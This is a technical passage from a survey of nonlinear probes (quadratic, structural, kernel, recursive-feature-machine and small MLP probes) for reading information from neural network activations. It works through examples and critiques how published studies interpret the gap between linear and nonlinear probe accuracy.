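The clearest exception was ResNet-18, the most modern of the networks, where the quadratic probe did substantially better than the linear one in the first two layers. However, the quadratic probe was already well above chance in all the networks before any training. When many labels were wrong, its accuracy in the first two layers of the untrained ResNet-18 exceeded the best accuracy the network reached during training. Training barely changed the probe's accuracy in the first layer. Its success in these early layers is therefore weak evidence of what the network learned. The probe is mostly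 classifying the images itself, since the early layers, with 16,384 dimensions, pass them on in recognizable form.

### Choosing rank, degree and penalty

**Rank.** A single product is a sensible first step beyond a linear probe. It has few weights, and it predicted agreement better than the full quadratic did and detected wrong responses about as well. It is also the easiest to interpret, because its two factors are unique apart from their scale and order. A sum of two or more products can be written in several ways. For example, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ equals ½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂), so training could find either pair.

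If a rank-1 probe beats a linear one, a researcher can check what p·h and q·h each track. If each tracks a recognizable fact, such as grammatical number in the agreement test, the probe probably computed the comparison itself. If p and q point in nearly the same direction, the probe is using the distance from zero along one axis, as in the BlueDot network.

A probe of degree three or higher makes sense when there is a specific reason to expect a product of three or more facts, or when there are enough examples to test whether the higher degree helps. Oldfield and colleagues trained their fifth-degree probes on tens of thousands of prompts. Massive activations can also dominate the score at high degrees, because a value of 100 becomes 10,000 when squared and 10 billion at the fifth power. Rescaling each coordinate by its typical size, or removing the dominant direction, reduces this problem.

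**Regularization.** Penalizing the product terms more heavily than the linear ones lets the probe fall back to a linear probe when the products don't help. Freezing a trained linear probe before adding products, as Oldfield and colleagues do, has a similar effect. For the Gaussian formula, Zhu and Khalili replace each class's covariance with

(1 − λ)(class covariance + pooled covariance) + λ × (average variance) × I

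where I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. As λ approaches 1, both covariances become multiples of I. If the two classes have the same average variance, the result is a linear probe along the difference between the class means. Otherwise a term in the squared length of h remains, so the probe can still separate the classes by how large their activations are.

**Sample size.** When there are fewer examples than dimensions, such as 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the Gaussian formula can't be applied without some such adjustment. A full quadratic probe is realistic only after reducing the number of inputs. Eight input directions give 36 second-degree terms, and 60 give 1,830. The directions with the most variance are convenient inputs, but they can miss a fact that causes little variation. Scores from linear probes are better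 inputs when labels for the separate facts are available.

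## Structural and kernel probes

A structural probe is a quadratic probe that takes a pair of words. It tests whether a network's activations encode a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In that sentence's tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it comes right before "was".

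Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, multiply each word's activation vector by a matrix B and measure the squared distance between the results:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B so that d matches the tree distance between every pair of words in sentences that people have parsed. For a new sentence, the probe's tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

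### Three words and a matrix

Take the sentence "Dogs chase cats", whose tree links each noun to the verb. Suppose the network has three dimensions, and the third separates nouns from verbs:

dogs = (1, 0, 3), chase = (0, 0, 0), cats = (0, 1, 3)

Let B keep the first two coordinates and drop the third.

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
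| dogs, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before B is applied, the two nouns are the closest pair, so the minimum spanning tree wrongly links them to each other. Applying B corrects all three distances and the tree.

Squaring the distances matters once a verb has three words attached to it. With ordinary distances, those three words would each have to be 1 from the verb and 2 from one another. Two words can be that far apart only if they lie on opposite sides of the verb, and three words can't all be opposite each other. Squared distances work if every link has its own perpendicular direction of length 1, because by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them. This takes n − 1 dimensions for a sentence of n words. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better,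 and that giving B more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gain.

Researchers often call this probe linear because B is a linear map, but the score is quadratic. With A = BᵀB, it is

d(i, j) = hᵢᵀAhᵢ − 2hᵢᵀAhⱼ + hⱼᵀAhⱼ

and every term multiplies two activations. The class is narrower than that of general quadratic probes, since the score depends only on the difference between the two vectors and can't be negative.

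### What the probe can do with word order

Because the probe itself compares the words, it can build a partly correct tree without using the network's grammar. Suppose one direction in the activations encodes a word's position in the sentence. The squared difference along that direction is 1 for neighbouring words and at least 4 for all others, so the probe links each word to the next. On Hewitt and Manning's newspaper sentences, almost half of the links in such a chain are correct.

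| Source of the tree | Links correct (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Weighted average of the sentence's word vectors | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors plus an untrained layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained layer mixes information between words but has learned nothing about grammar, and the trees the probe produced from it were mostly small variations on the chain. The probe scored 17 points higher on ELMo's trained layer, which is good evidence that training made more of the tree available.

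However, the extra information may not be purely grammatical. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) trained two syntactic probes on ordinary text and tested them on grammatical but meaningless sentences. For one probe, accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points across several language models, and its lead over the baselines on BERT shrank by 53%. Some of the original score must have come from cues from word meaning, such as which nouns usually go with which verbs.

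In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for other features that mislead structural probes. They trained the probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, along with an extension, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. They tested both probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences that varied one feature at a time.

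The distance between the words had a large effect on accuracy. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject from the verb by three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes were also less accurate on links deep in the tree. At a depth of 10, they did no better than using distances between the original activation vectors.

A noun next to the verb caused errors even in short sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". The Polar Probe made more mistakes when the nearby noun matched the subject in number and so could also have gone with the verb. The predictability of the words made little difference. This is consistent with the result on meaningless sentences, because an unexpected word can still have a familiar meaning.

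Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes learned to favour neighbours because most links in their training text join adjacent words. They also suggest that the models may store syntax nonlinearly or may not encode the whole tree. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. Reading direction probably contributes too. Mistral and Llama read from left to right, so their vector for "keys" can't depend on "are". BERT, which reads in both directions, made somewhat fewer errors of this kind. The probes still recovered trees much better than a chain did, but short links dominate ordinary text, so a score on it is a poor measure of how well the probes handle long ones.

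### Replacing the inner product with a kernel

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tested directly whether a nonlinear version recovers more. They started from the fact that a squared distance consists entirely of inner products. Writing x and y for Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ,

‖x − y‖² = x·x − 2x·y + y·y

A kernel k(x, y) is a similarity function that equals an inner product in some other, usually larger, space. Putting it in place of the inner product gives a squared distance in that space:

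d(i, j) = k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y)

Their main choices were

polynomial: k(x, y) = (x·y + c)ᵐ

radial basis function (RBF): k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

where m is the degree and σ, the bandwidth, sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. Labels still train only the matrix B, so the number of trained parameters is the same as before. White and colleagues present this as a way to make the probe more expressive without the many parameters of a neural network.

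Two probes with the same number of parameters can still differ in power. Suppose each word carries two facts, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and B passes them on unchanged as x = (a, b). For the words (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the ordinary squared distance is 8. With a second-degree polynomial kernel and c = 0, it is 4 − 2·4 + 4 = 0, because x·y is −2 and squaring removes the sign. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), x·y is 0, so the kernel gives 4 − 0 + 4 = 8. The kernel therefore treats two words as identical if a equals b in both words, and as far apart if a equals b in only one. This comparison of a with b comes from the square, which White and colleagues fixed before training, and not from B.

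### Six languages

White and colleagues tested the probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using up to 12,000 sentences per language. They also penalized either the squared entries of A, which keeps the entries small, or its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), which favours a low-rank matrix.

| Language | Links correct (%), linear | Polynomial | RBF | Rank correlation, linear | RBF |
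|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The rank correlation measures how well the probe orders all pairs of words by distance, not only the linked pairs. The RBF probe found significantly more links in every language, but its rank correlation was lower in three of them. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

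The formula for the RBF distance undermines this conclusion. Since k(x, x) and k(y, y) are both 1, and D = ‖x − y‖² is the original probe's squared distance,

d(i, j) = 2 − 2·exp(−D/2σ²)

For any matrix B, the RBF probe's distance rises whenever D, the original structural probe's distance, rises. Minimum spanning trees and rank correlations depend only on the order of the distances, so the two probes produce the same trees and the same rank correlation when they share the same B. The RBF probe therefore can't recover a tree that the original probe is unable to represent, and its advantage must come from how it finds B.

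White and colleagues give most of the explanation. With σ = 1, d is 0.79 when D is 1, 1.96 when D is 8, and never more than 2. A small change in D changes d about 33 times as much at D = 1 as at D = 8. Distant pairs therefore have little effect on training, which depends mostly on the close pairs that determine the links. That would raise the share of correct links and could lower the rank correlation, as happened in English, Finnish and Korean.

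Hewitt and Manning had already found a similar effect. Training on squared distance worked better than training on the distance itself, though both give the same tree. White and colleagues' formulas for the baseline use the unsquared distance. If their code does too, the baseline was weaker than it could have been, which explains part of the gain.

The polynomial kernel can change the order of distances, so it would be a better test of nonlinear storage. It found fewer links than the linear probe in four of the six languages.

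White and colleagues also point out that the RBF kernel resembles self-attention, in which the weight that one word gives another is proportional to

exp((Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ)/√n)

Here K and Q are learned matrices and n is the number of dimensions they project to. If the vectors Bh all have length 1, then any two of them, x and y, satisfy ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y, and with σ² = √n the RBF kernel is proportional to exp(x·y/√n). This matches the attention formula up to a constant factor if K and Q both equal B. In BERT they are separate matrices, so one word can attend strongly to another that attends only weakly to it, while a kernel is always symmetric. The resemblance makes the RBF kernel reasonable to try, but the experiment doesn't specifically support it, because the original probe can produce the same trees.

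### A second version of the nonlinear probe

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, couldn't reproduce these results because they found the description of the distance unclear. They instead applied a nonlinear function φ to each word's projected vector and then measured the distance:

d(i, j) = ‖φ(Bhᵢ) − φ(Bhⱼ)‖

On the last layer of BERT, the RBF probe got 69.7% of links right, compared with 66.7% for the linear probe. On BERT-large, the RBF probe got 60.8% and the linear probe got 60.1%.

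As printed, their RBF function exp(−‖Bh‖²/2σ²) gives each word a single number. Words would then lie on a line, so the minimum spanning tree would always be a chain. If the code applies the function to each coordinate separately, the probe is a small neural network with a fixed activation function. It could represent trees that the original probe can't, which would make the comparison more relevant to nonlinear storage than White and colleagues' RBF result. Even so, a gain of 0.7 to 3 points is small for such a change.

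### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel can also turn an ordinary probe on single activation vectors into a nonlinear one. Kernel ridge regression stores n labelled activations h₁ to hₙ and scores a new activation by its similarity to each:

score(h) = α₁k(h, h₁) + … + αₙk(h, hₙ)

Let K now be the table of similarities between the stored activations, y the list of their labels and I the identity matrix. The weights are

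α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

where λ penalizes complicated functions. There is one weight per stored example, so with an RBF kernel and λ close to 0 the probe can fit any labels on distinct activations.

The bandwidth σ and the penalty λ determine how much of the answer the probe can supply. In the agreement example, suppose that the two directions are perpendicular with length 1 and that the probe stores one example of each combination of a and b. Two cases that differ in one fact have similarity s = exp(−2/σ²). Solving for the weights shows that the probe's score is the correct label multiplied by

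- (1 − s²)/(1 − s² + λ) if the label is a
- (1 − s)²/((1 − s)² + λ) if the label is ab, which requires comparing the facts

| Bandwidth σ | Penalty λ | Score for reading a | Score for comparing a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

With a wide bandwidth and a substantial penalty, the probe can still read a stored fact but can barely compare two. The score of 0.06 has the right sign, but a little noise would hide it. Lowering the penalty restores this ability.

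The effect of λ depends on the amount of data. Storing N copies of each case is equivalent to dividing λ by N, so settings that keep a probe nearly linear on 100 examples may not do so on 10,000. A very narrow bandwidth also makes the probe memorize, because each stored example affects only its immediate neighbourhood and the score for most new activations is close to zero. Results are therefore worth reporting for a range of σ and λ. Success at a wide bandwidth with a strong penalty leaves less room for the probe's own inference than success only at a narrow one.

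Kernel probes also need enough data to be useful. With only 300 texts, as Hai and Li found, they did worse than linear probes.

### The same frequency on two scales

Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, had far more data. They compared linear, multilayer and RBF kernel probes on the 512-dimensional output of CLAP, a network trained to match recordings with written descriptions. The kernel probe used λ = 0.001 and up to 10,000 stored examples.

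One target was a sound's spectral centroid, the average of its frequencies weighted by their strength. They measured it in both hertz and semitones, a logarithmic scale on which each doubling of frequency adds 12. The table gives R² for four of their five datasets.

| Recordings | Hertz, linear | Hertz, kernel | Semitones, linear | Semitones, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | below −1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
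| Single musical notes | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Speech | below −1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Songs | below −1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Martel and colleagues conclude that the centroid in hertz generally lies on a curved surface that no single linear direction can recover. Changing the scale to semitones makes a linear probe work, which resembles the wrong-label problem in Othello-GPT, but the choice of scale can't account for the size of the failure in hertz. If centroids are spread evenly between 500 and 5,000 Hz, a weighted sum that gives the exact value in semitones also explains about 93% of the variance in hertz, once rescaled. On white noise the linear probe explained 97% of the variance in semitones, so a well-fitted linear probe should have done well in hertz too.

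An R² below −1 is much worse than always guessing the average, which a linear probe can do by setting every weight to zero except the constant. Unfinished training is therefore a more likely cause than the probe's linearity. Martel and colleagues trained the linear probe in small steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Unless they rescaled the targets first, the constant could have moved by only about 31 in the roughly 31,000 steps available on white noise, while the targets were in the thousands. The kernel probe avoids this problem because it has an exact solution. A large gap between a linear and a kernel probe can therefore reflect how each was fitted as well as which functions each can represent.

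Three of the other audio networks in the study serve as a negative control because they remove differences in overall volume before processing a recording. The kernel probe's R² for loudness on these networks was between −0.50 and −0.29, so the probe couldn't recover the discarded information.

### Recursive feature machines

A standard RBF kernel treats every direction in the activations alike. Recursive feature machines (RFMs), from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues, learn which directions should count. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used them to detect concepts in language models, in work later published in *Science*, as MIT News reported. Their kernel is

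k(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))/L)

where L is the bandwidth. The matrix M plays the same part as A in the structural probe. It starts as the identity, and training then repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel ridge probe with the current M.
2. At each training example, compute the gradient of the probe's score, which shows how the score changes as each activation changes. Multiply the gradient by its own transpose, average the resulting matrices over all examples, and use the average as the new M.

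Directions that strongly affect the score get more weight in the distance, which amounts to a narrower bandwidth along them. The main eigenvectors of M are the directions that matter most for the concept.

An RFM's final reading can be linear or nonlinear, depending on how the RFM is used. A single-layer RFM scores activations with the kernel itself, so it is nonlinear. The aggregated version projects every layer's activations onto the main eigenvectors and passes the projections to a second predictor. If that predictor is another RFM, the reading is nonlinear. If it is linear regression, the result is an ordinary linear probe on several layers, although a nonlinear method chose its directions.

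In the agreement example, the score ab has gradient (b, a) with respect to (a, b). Multiplying this gradient by its transpose gives a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and ab elsewhere, and ab averages to zero over the four cases. M therefore gives equal weight to both directions and no weight to any others. Linear regression on the two projections still fails, for the same reason as any other linear probe. A second RFM succeeds because it can compare the two projections.

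The table gives F1 scores on Llama-3.1-8B for two hallucination benchmarks (HaluEval and FAVA) and for the detection of harmful, toxic and untruthful content.

| Directions | Final reading | HaluEval | FAVA | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | Linear regression | 0.922 | 0.603 | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Best single layer | RFM | 0.917 | 0.614 | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
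| All layers, from linear regression | Linear regression | 0.931 | 0.620 | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.884 |
| All layers, from RFMs | Linear regression | 0.938 | 0.652 | 0.815 | 0.645 | 0.890 |
| All layers, from RFMs | RFM | 0.939 | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.870 |

A nonlinear final reading had no consistent advantage. On a single layer, the RFM beat linear regression on two of the five benchmarks. With RFM directions from all layers, a second RFM clearly beat linear regression only on ToxicChat, and did much worse on AgentHarm. The ToxicChat advantage nearly disappeared on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, where linear regression at both stages scored 0.754 and RFMs at both stages scored 0.751.

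RFMs were more useful for choosing directions. When linear regression did the final reading, RFM directions beat those from linear regression on four of the five benchmarks, but by at most 0.032, and the FAVA scores varied by about 0.05 between data splits. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also found RFM directions reliable for detecting concepts on 11 tasks. It projected the last token's activation onto one direction per layer and fitted a linear model to that single number, so the probe could not combine separate facts.

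## Small multilayer probes

The researcher chooses a kernel probe's similarity function before training. A multilayer (MLP) probe instead learns from the labels how to combine activations. With one hidden layer, its score is

score = v₁g(u₁·h + b₁) + … + vₘg(uₘ·h + bₘ) + c

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the activations using its own weights u, adds a constant b, and applies a nonlinear function g, usually ReLU. The output layer multiplies each unit's value by a weight v and adds the results. With enough units, such a probe can approximate any continuous function of the activations over a limited range. Therefore, only the probe's size and training limit how much inference it adds.

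### What each control does

The width m is the number of hidden units, and so the number of directions along which the probe's score can vary nonlinearly. Adding layers lets later units combine the outputs of earlier ones.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, which amounts to a penalty on squared weights. With ReLU units, it also limits how many units the probe uses. Multiplying a unit's u and b by a positive number t and dividing its v by t leaves its contribution to the score unchanged. The penalty on u and v becomes

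t²‖u‖² + v²/t²

which is smallest when the two terms are equal, and then comes to 2‖u‖|v|. The probe in effect pays for the sum of these products over all units. Like the L1 penalty used to choose neurons, this tends to push some of them to exactly zero, which removes whole units.

Dropout sets a random share of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, so the probe can't rely on any single unit and spreads what it learns over many. Early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps, in the hope that the probe learns general patterns before individual exceptions. Training on fewer examples gives the probe fewer words to memorize.

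### Which controls reduced memorization

Hewitt and Liang tested each of these controls over a range of values, except depth, for which they compared probes with one and two hidden layers. They probed ELMo's first layer on two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and predicting dependency edges, which are the links in a sentence's parse tree. In the control task for dependency edges, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

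Their default probes had 1,000 units per hidden layer and no dropout. The table shows percent accuracy on tagging, and its last column shows selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Tagging probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
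| One hidden layer, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy by 12.2 points and real accuracy by only 0.1. The narrow probe still memorized far more than the rank-10 linear probe, with a control accuracy of 80.6% compared with 64.0%. If the width of 10 in the paper's table is right (one sentence of the text gives 45), both probes pass everything through ten weighted sums and have the same number of weights. They would then differ only in the ReLU, which would account for the gap in control accuracy.

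Dropout slightly reduced selectivity here, probably because each word keeps the same random tag in the test sentences, so memorizing the tag isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Dropout encourages a probe to recognize words more reliably in new contexts, which helps on the control task too. In both hidden-layer probes, it raised accuracy on the random tags as well as on the real ones.

The dependency task was harder to control.

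| Edge probe | Real edges | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, 40% dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, 40% dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Two hidden layers, 50 units each | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

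The bilinear probe multiplies weighted sums of the two words' activations. Dropout helped this probe a lot but barely changed the probes with hidden layers. Weight decay made the one-hidden-layer probe more selective but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Early stopping also helped on this task but made little difference to tagging.

Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences raised selectivity for tagging but sharply reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Part of the gain for tagging is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer of the test words.

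The extra flexibility brought some real improvement. Most of the hidden-layer probe's advantage in tagging came from telling whether a word before a noun was an adjective or a noun, as with "rental" in "rental equipment". The same flexibility may have caused its errors on names such as "Environmental Systems", discussed earlier.

### The same tests on newer models

The pattern seen in ELMo, a 2018 model, has held up in later models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the comparison on 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages, using MLP probes with a 64-unit hidden layer. They probed for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for its lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. The MLP probes were slightly more accurate at identifying lexemes at most depths, but the linear probes were more selective on average for both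 properties.

Li and Subramani interpret the MLP's lower selectivity as a sign that its extra capacity picks up spurious correlations. That is reasonable for inflection, where selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. For lexemes, selectivity was close to zero with either probe, but a network could represent lexemes perfectly and still give that result, because the real task, like the control task, mostly requires looking up words. "Walked" nearly always belongs to "walk", just as it always has the same random label in the control task.

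*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how a probe's accuracy can mislead without a control. Its MLP probes included an object's colour in their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. The control probes did as well or better, scoring 88.2% against the MLP probes' 82.4% on one Llama model, and the study rejected all six results. The labels contained only about eight colours, so a probe could include nearly all of them in its ten guesses without any information about the object.

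### The probe gap

Researchers often want to know how much an MLP probe adds to a linear one. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, calls this the probe gap:

gap = MLP accuracy − linear accuracy

Billa measured it in Gemma-2-2B on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". The MLP had 512 hidden units and learned a correction to the activation vector. The corrected vector then went through the model's own output layer. The table gives the best accuracy across the layers tested.

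| Prompts | Model's own answers | Linear | MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.778 | 0.711 | 0.954 | 0.243 |
| Arithmetic | 0.657 | 0.686 | 0.904 | 0.218 |
| Word changes | 0.623 | 0.512 | 0.647 | 0.135 |
| Analogies | 0.716 | 0.451 | 0.629 | 0.177 |
| Geography | 0.601 | 0.280 | 1.000 | 0.720 |

The geography result looks like strong evidence of nonlinear storage, but the linear figure doesn't come from a trained probe. It comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to earlier activations. If the model stores "France" along a direction that later layers have yet to rotate into the one the output layer reads, the logit lens misses it and a fitted linear probe finds it. Billa acknowledges that the lens measures alignment with one particular projection, not whether the answer is linearly decodable in general. Adding a fitted linear probe would split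 the gap in two:

gap = (MLP − fitted linear probe) + (fitted linear probe − logit lens)

Only the first part bears on nonlinearity. Billa tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. This made answers readable two to five layers earlier, but still later than with the MLP. Billa takes the remaining difference as confirmation of nonlinear encoding. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output on general text, so it is not a linear probe fitted to these answers.

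The MLP may also have supplied some of the answers. It has about 2.4 million weights but was trained on only 451 examples, 80% of the 564 geography prompts. There are only about 200 countries, so answers must recur, and if cities also recur across the training and test sets, the probe can memorize which country each is in. Its perfect score on geography is suspicious because the model itself answered only 60.1% of the prompts correctly. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the MLP passed 50% accuracy at layer 1. If it can read "Wednesday" at that layer, it only has to learn that Thursday comes next.

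The activations can contain more information than the MLP's score indicates, although Billa treats that score as an upper limit. On analogies, the model answered 71.6% correctly, while the MLP's accuracy never exceeded 62.9%.

A positive gap can therefore mean that the predictor stores the fact nonlinearly, that the probe works it out from facts stored linearly, or that the linear probe was badly fitted. Memorization can also widen the gap. Hewitt and Liang's results show that the size of the gap does little to distinguish these explanations. They compared ELMo's two trained layers with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

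| Activations | Bilinear, edges (%) | One hidden layer, edges (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 79.9 | 86.5 | 6.6 |
| First trained layer | 89.7 | 92.5 | 2.8 |
| Second trained layer | 84.5 | 89.5 | 5.0 |

The untrained layer had the largest gap. This was also true in tagging, where its gap was 0.8 points and the other two were 0.1 and 0.4. If the gap measured nonlinear knowledge, the untrained layer would have the most.

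A gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because a nonlinear probe may gain nothing even when the activations lie on a curved surface. Hai and Li simulated two groups of activations on the surface of a sphere and added noise. Kernel and MLP probes did no better than linear ones wherever the curvature should have mattered most. Even a method given the true sphere, which measured distances along its surface, only matched the linear probe, with AUROCs of 0.934 and 0.933 in one setting.

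### Viewpoints, spatial relations and personas

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses both linear and MLP probes. The MLP probes scored higher but did not change any conclusion. The models read descriptions of someone turning on the spot, for example right by 270 degrees and then left by 90. Linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were less accurate on the direction the person ended up facing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, accuracy on this final direction rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28.

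MLP probes raised accuracy for both Qwen and the text-only LLaMA2-7B. Qwen still did better, and its accuracy still rose and fell over the same layers, so Yang and colleagues kept the linear probes for their main experiments. That was a sound choice for comparing models and layers, but the higher MLP scores would be hard to interpret as a measure of what either model knows, because an MLP can combine the direction and angle of a turn itself, even if the model never does. For example, after a first turn of 90 or 270 degrees, the person faces 90 degrees to the right of the start if they turned right by 90 or left by 270, which is the same kind of combination as in the agreement example.

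Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, found a case where an MLP recovered almost nothing that the linear probe missed. They trained probes on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to identify which of 16 spatial relations a caption contains. They then changed the relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", and measured how often the probe gave the new answer. They subtracted chance accuracy from this rate, so the maximum score is about 0.94.

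| Input to the probe | Linear | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| CLIP, layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

The gain at the last layer is about five of the 242 test captions. At layer 2 the MLP gained much more, but it only matched what the same MLP got from counting the words in the caption. Garg and Shani conclude that the relation is lost by the last layer rather than encoded nonlinearly.

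The results on word counts weaken this evidence somewhat. The counts include the relation word, yet the MLP did much worse on them than the linear probe. With 1,196 training captions, some of them used for early stopping, the MLP evidently hadn't learned to use all the information in its input, and it could have missed a nonlinear code in CLIP for the same reason. Better evidence comes from a linear probe on the tokens of the relation word itself, which scored 0.930. The other CLIP probes read the vector at the end of the caption, which CLIP uses to represent the whole text. The model clearly encodes the relation word, but little of that information reaches the vector at the end.

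Malik and ElSherief (2026) got mixed results in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji or one that refuses to answer. They trained a linear probe to detect the instruction, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes did no better than chance. This required removing 18 to 23 directions per persona.

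They also tried extracting the directions with MLP probes. The two kinds of probe did about equally well at strengthening or weakening a persona in the model's answers, except that the MLP was about 50% better at strengthening the Chinese-language persona.

The probes differed much more after the linear removal. Across the six personas, linear probes had accuracies between 0.49 and 0.55, MLPs between 0.63 and 0.77, and kernel probes between 0.73 and 0.79, so some information about the persona remained in nonlinear form. But the procedure creates this gap by deleting only what linear probes can read, much as the linear removal of chemical composition left traces that boosted trees could read. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model stores personas nonlinearly. The kernel probe also beat the MLP on every persona, so the MLP again missed some of the available information.

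### Adding one unit at a time

A researcher who tries only a linear probe and a wide MLP learns nothing about how much nonlinearity the answer requires. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) instead trained MLP probes of many widths to read how much of a task a robot-control model had left to do. At each width it trained a second probe on shuffled labels and asked whether extra capacity helped more on the real ones. The same idea works in smaller steps:

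1. Choose the data split and controls, and list the facts from which a probe could work out the answer.
2. Fit a linear probe with several penalties and keep the one that does best on validation data.
3. Add one ReLU unit beside the linear part, with its output weight at zero so that the score starts out unchanged. Retrain everything from several random starts and keep the best on validation data.
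4. Train probes of the same width on the control labels and on the listed facts alone.
5. Add further units until the gain is no larger than the variation between random starts, or until control accuracy rises as fast as real accuracy.
6. Score the chosen probe once on the test data, and report the results for every width.

Keeping the linear part makes the first unit surprisingly powerful. For two facts x and y, each +1 or −1,

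2·max(0, x + y) − x − y = |x + y|

which is 2 when they agree and 0 when they don't. One unit is therefore enough to compare two facts.

In the example at the end of the section on controls, the question is whether an odd number of the facts a, b and c are true, and the predictor has already stored the product ab as a direction. The answer is yes exactly when ab equals c. The table gives invented accuracies in percent, assuming a little noise in the readings.

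| Hidden units | Activations | a, b and c alone | Random label for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| 1 | 97 | 86 | 58 |
| 2 | 97 | 97 | 60 |
| 64 | 98 | 97 | 88 |

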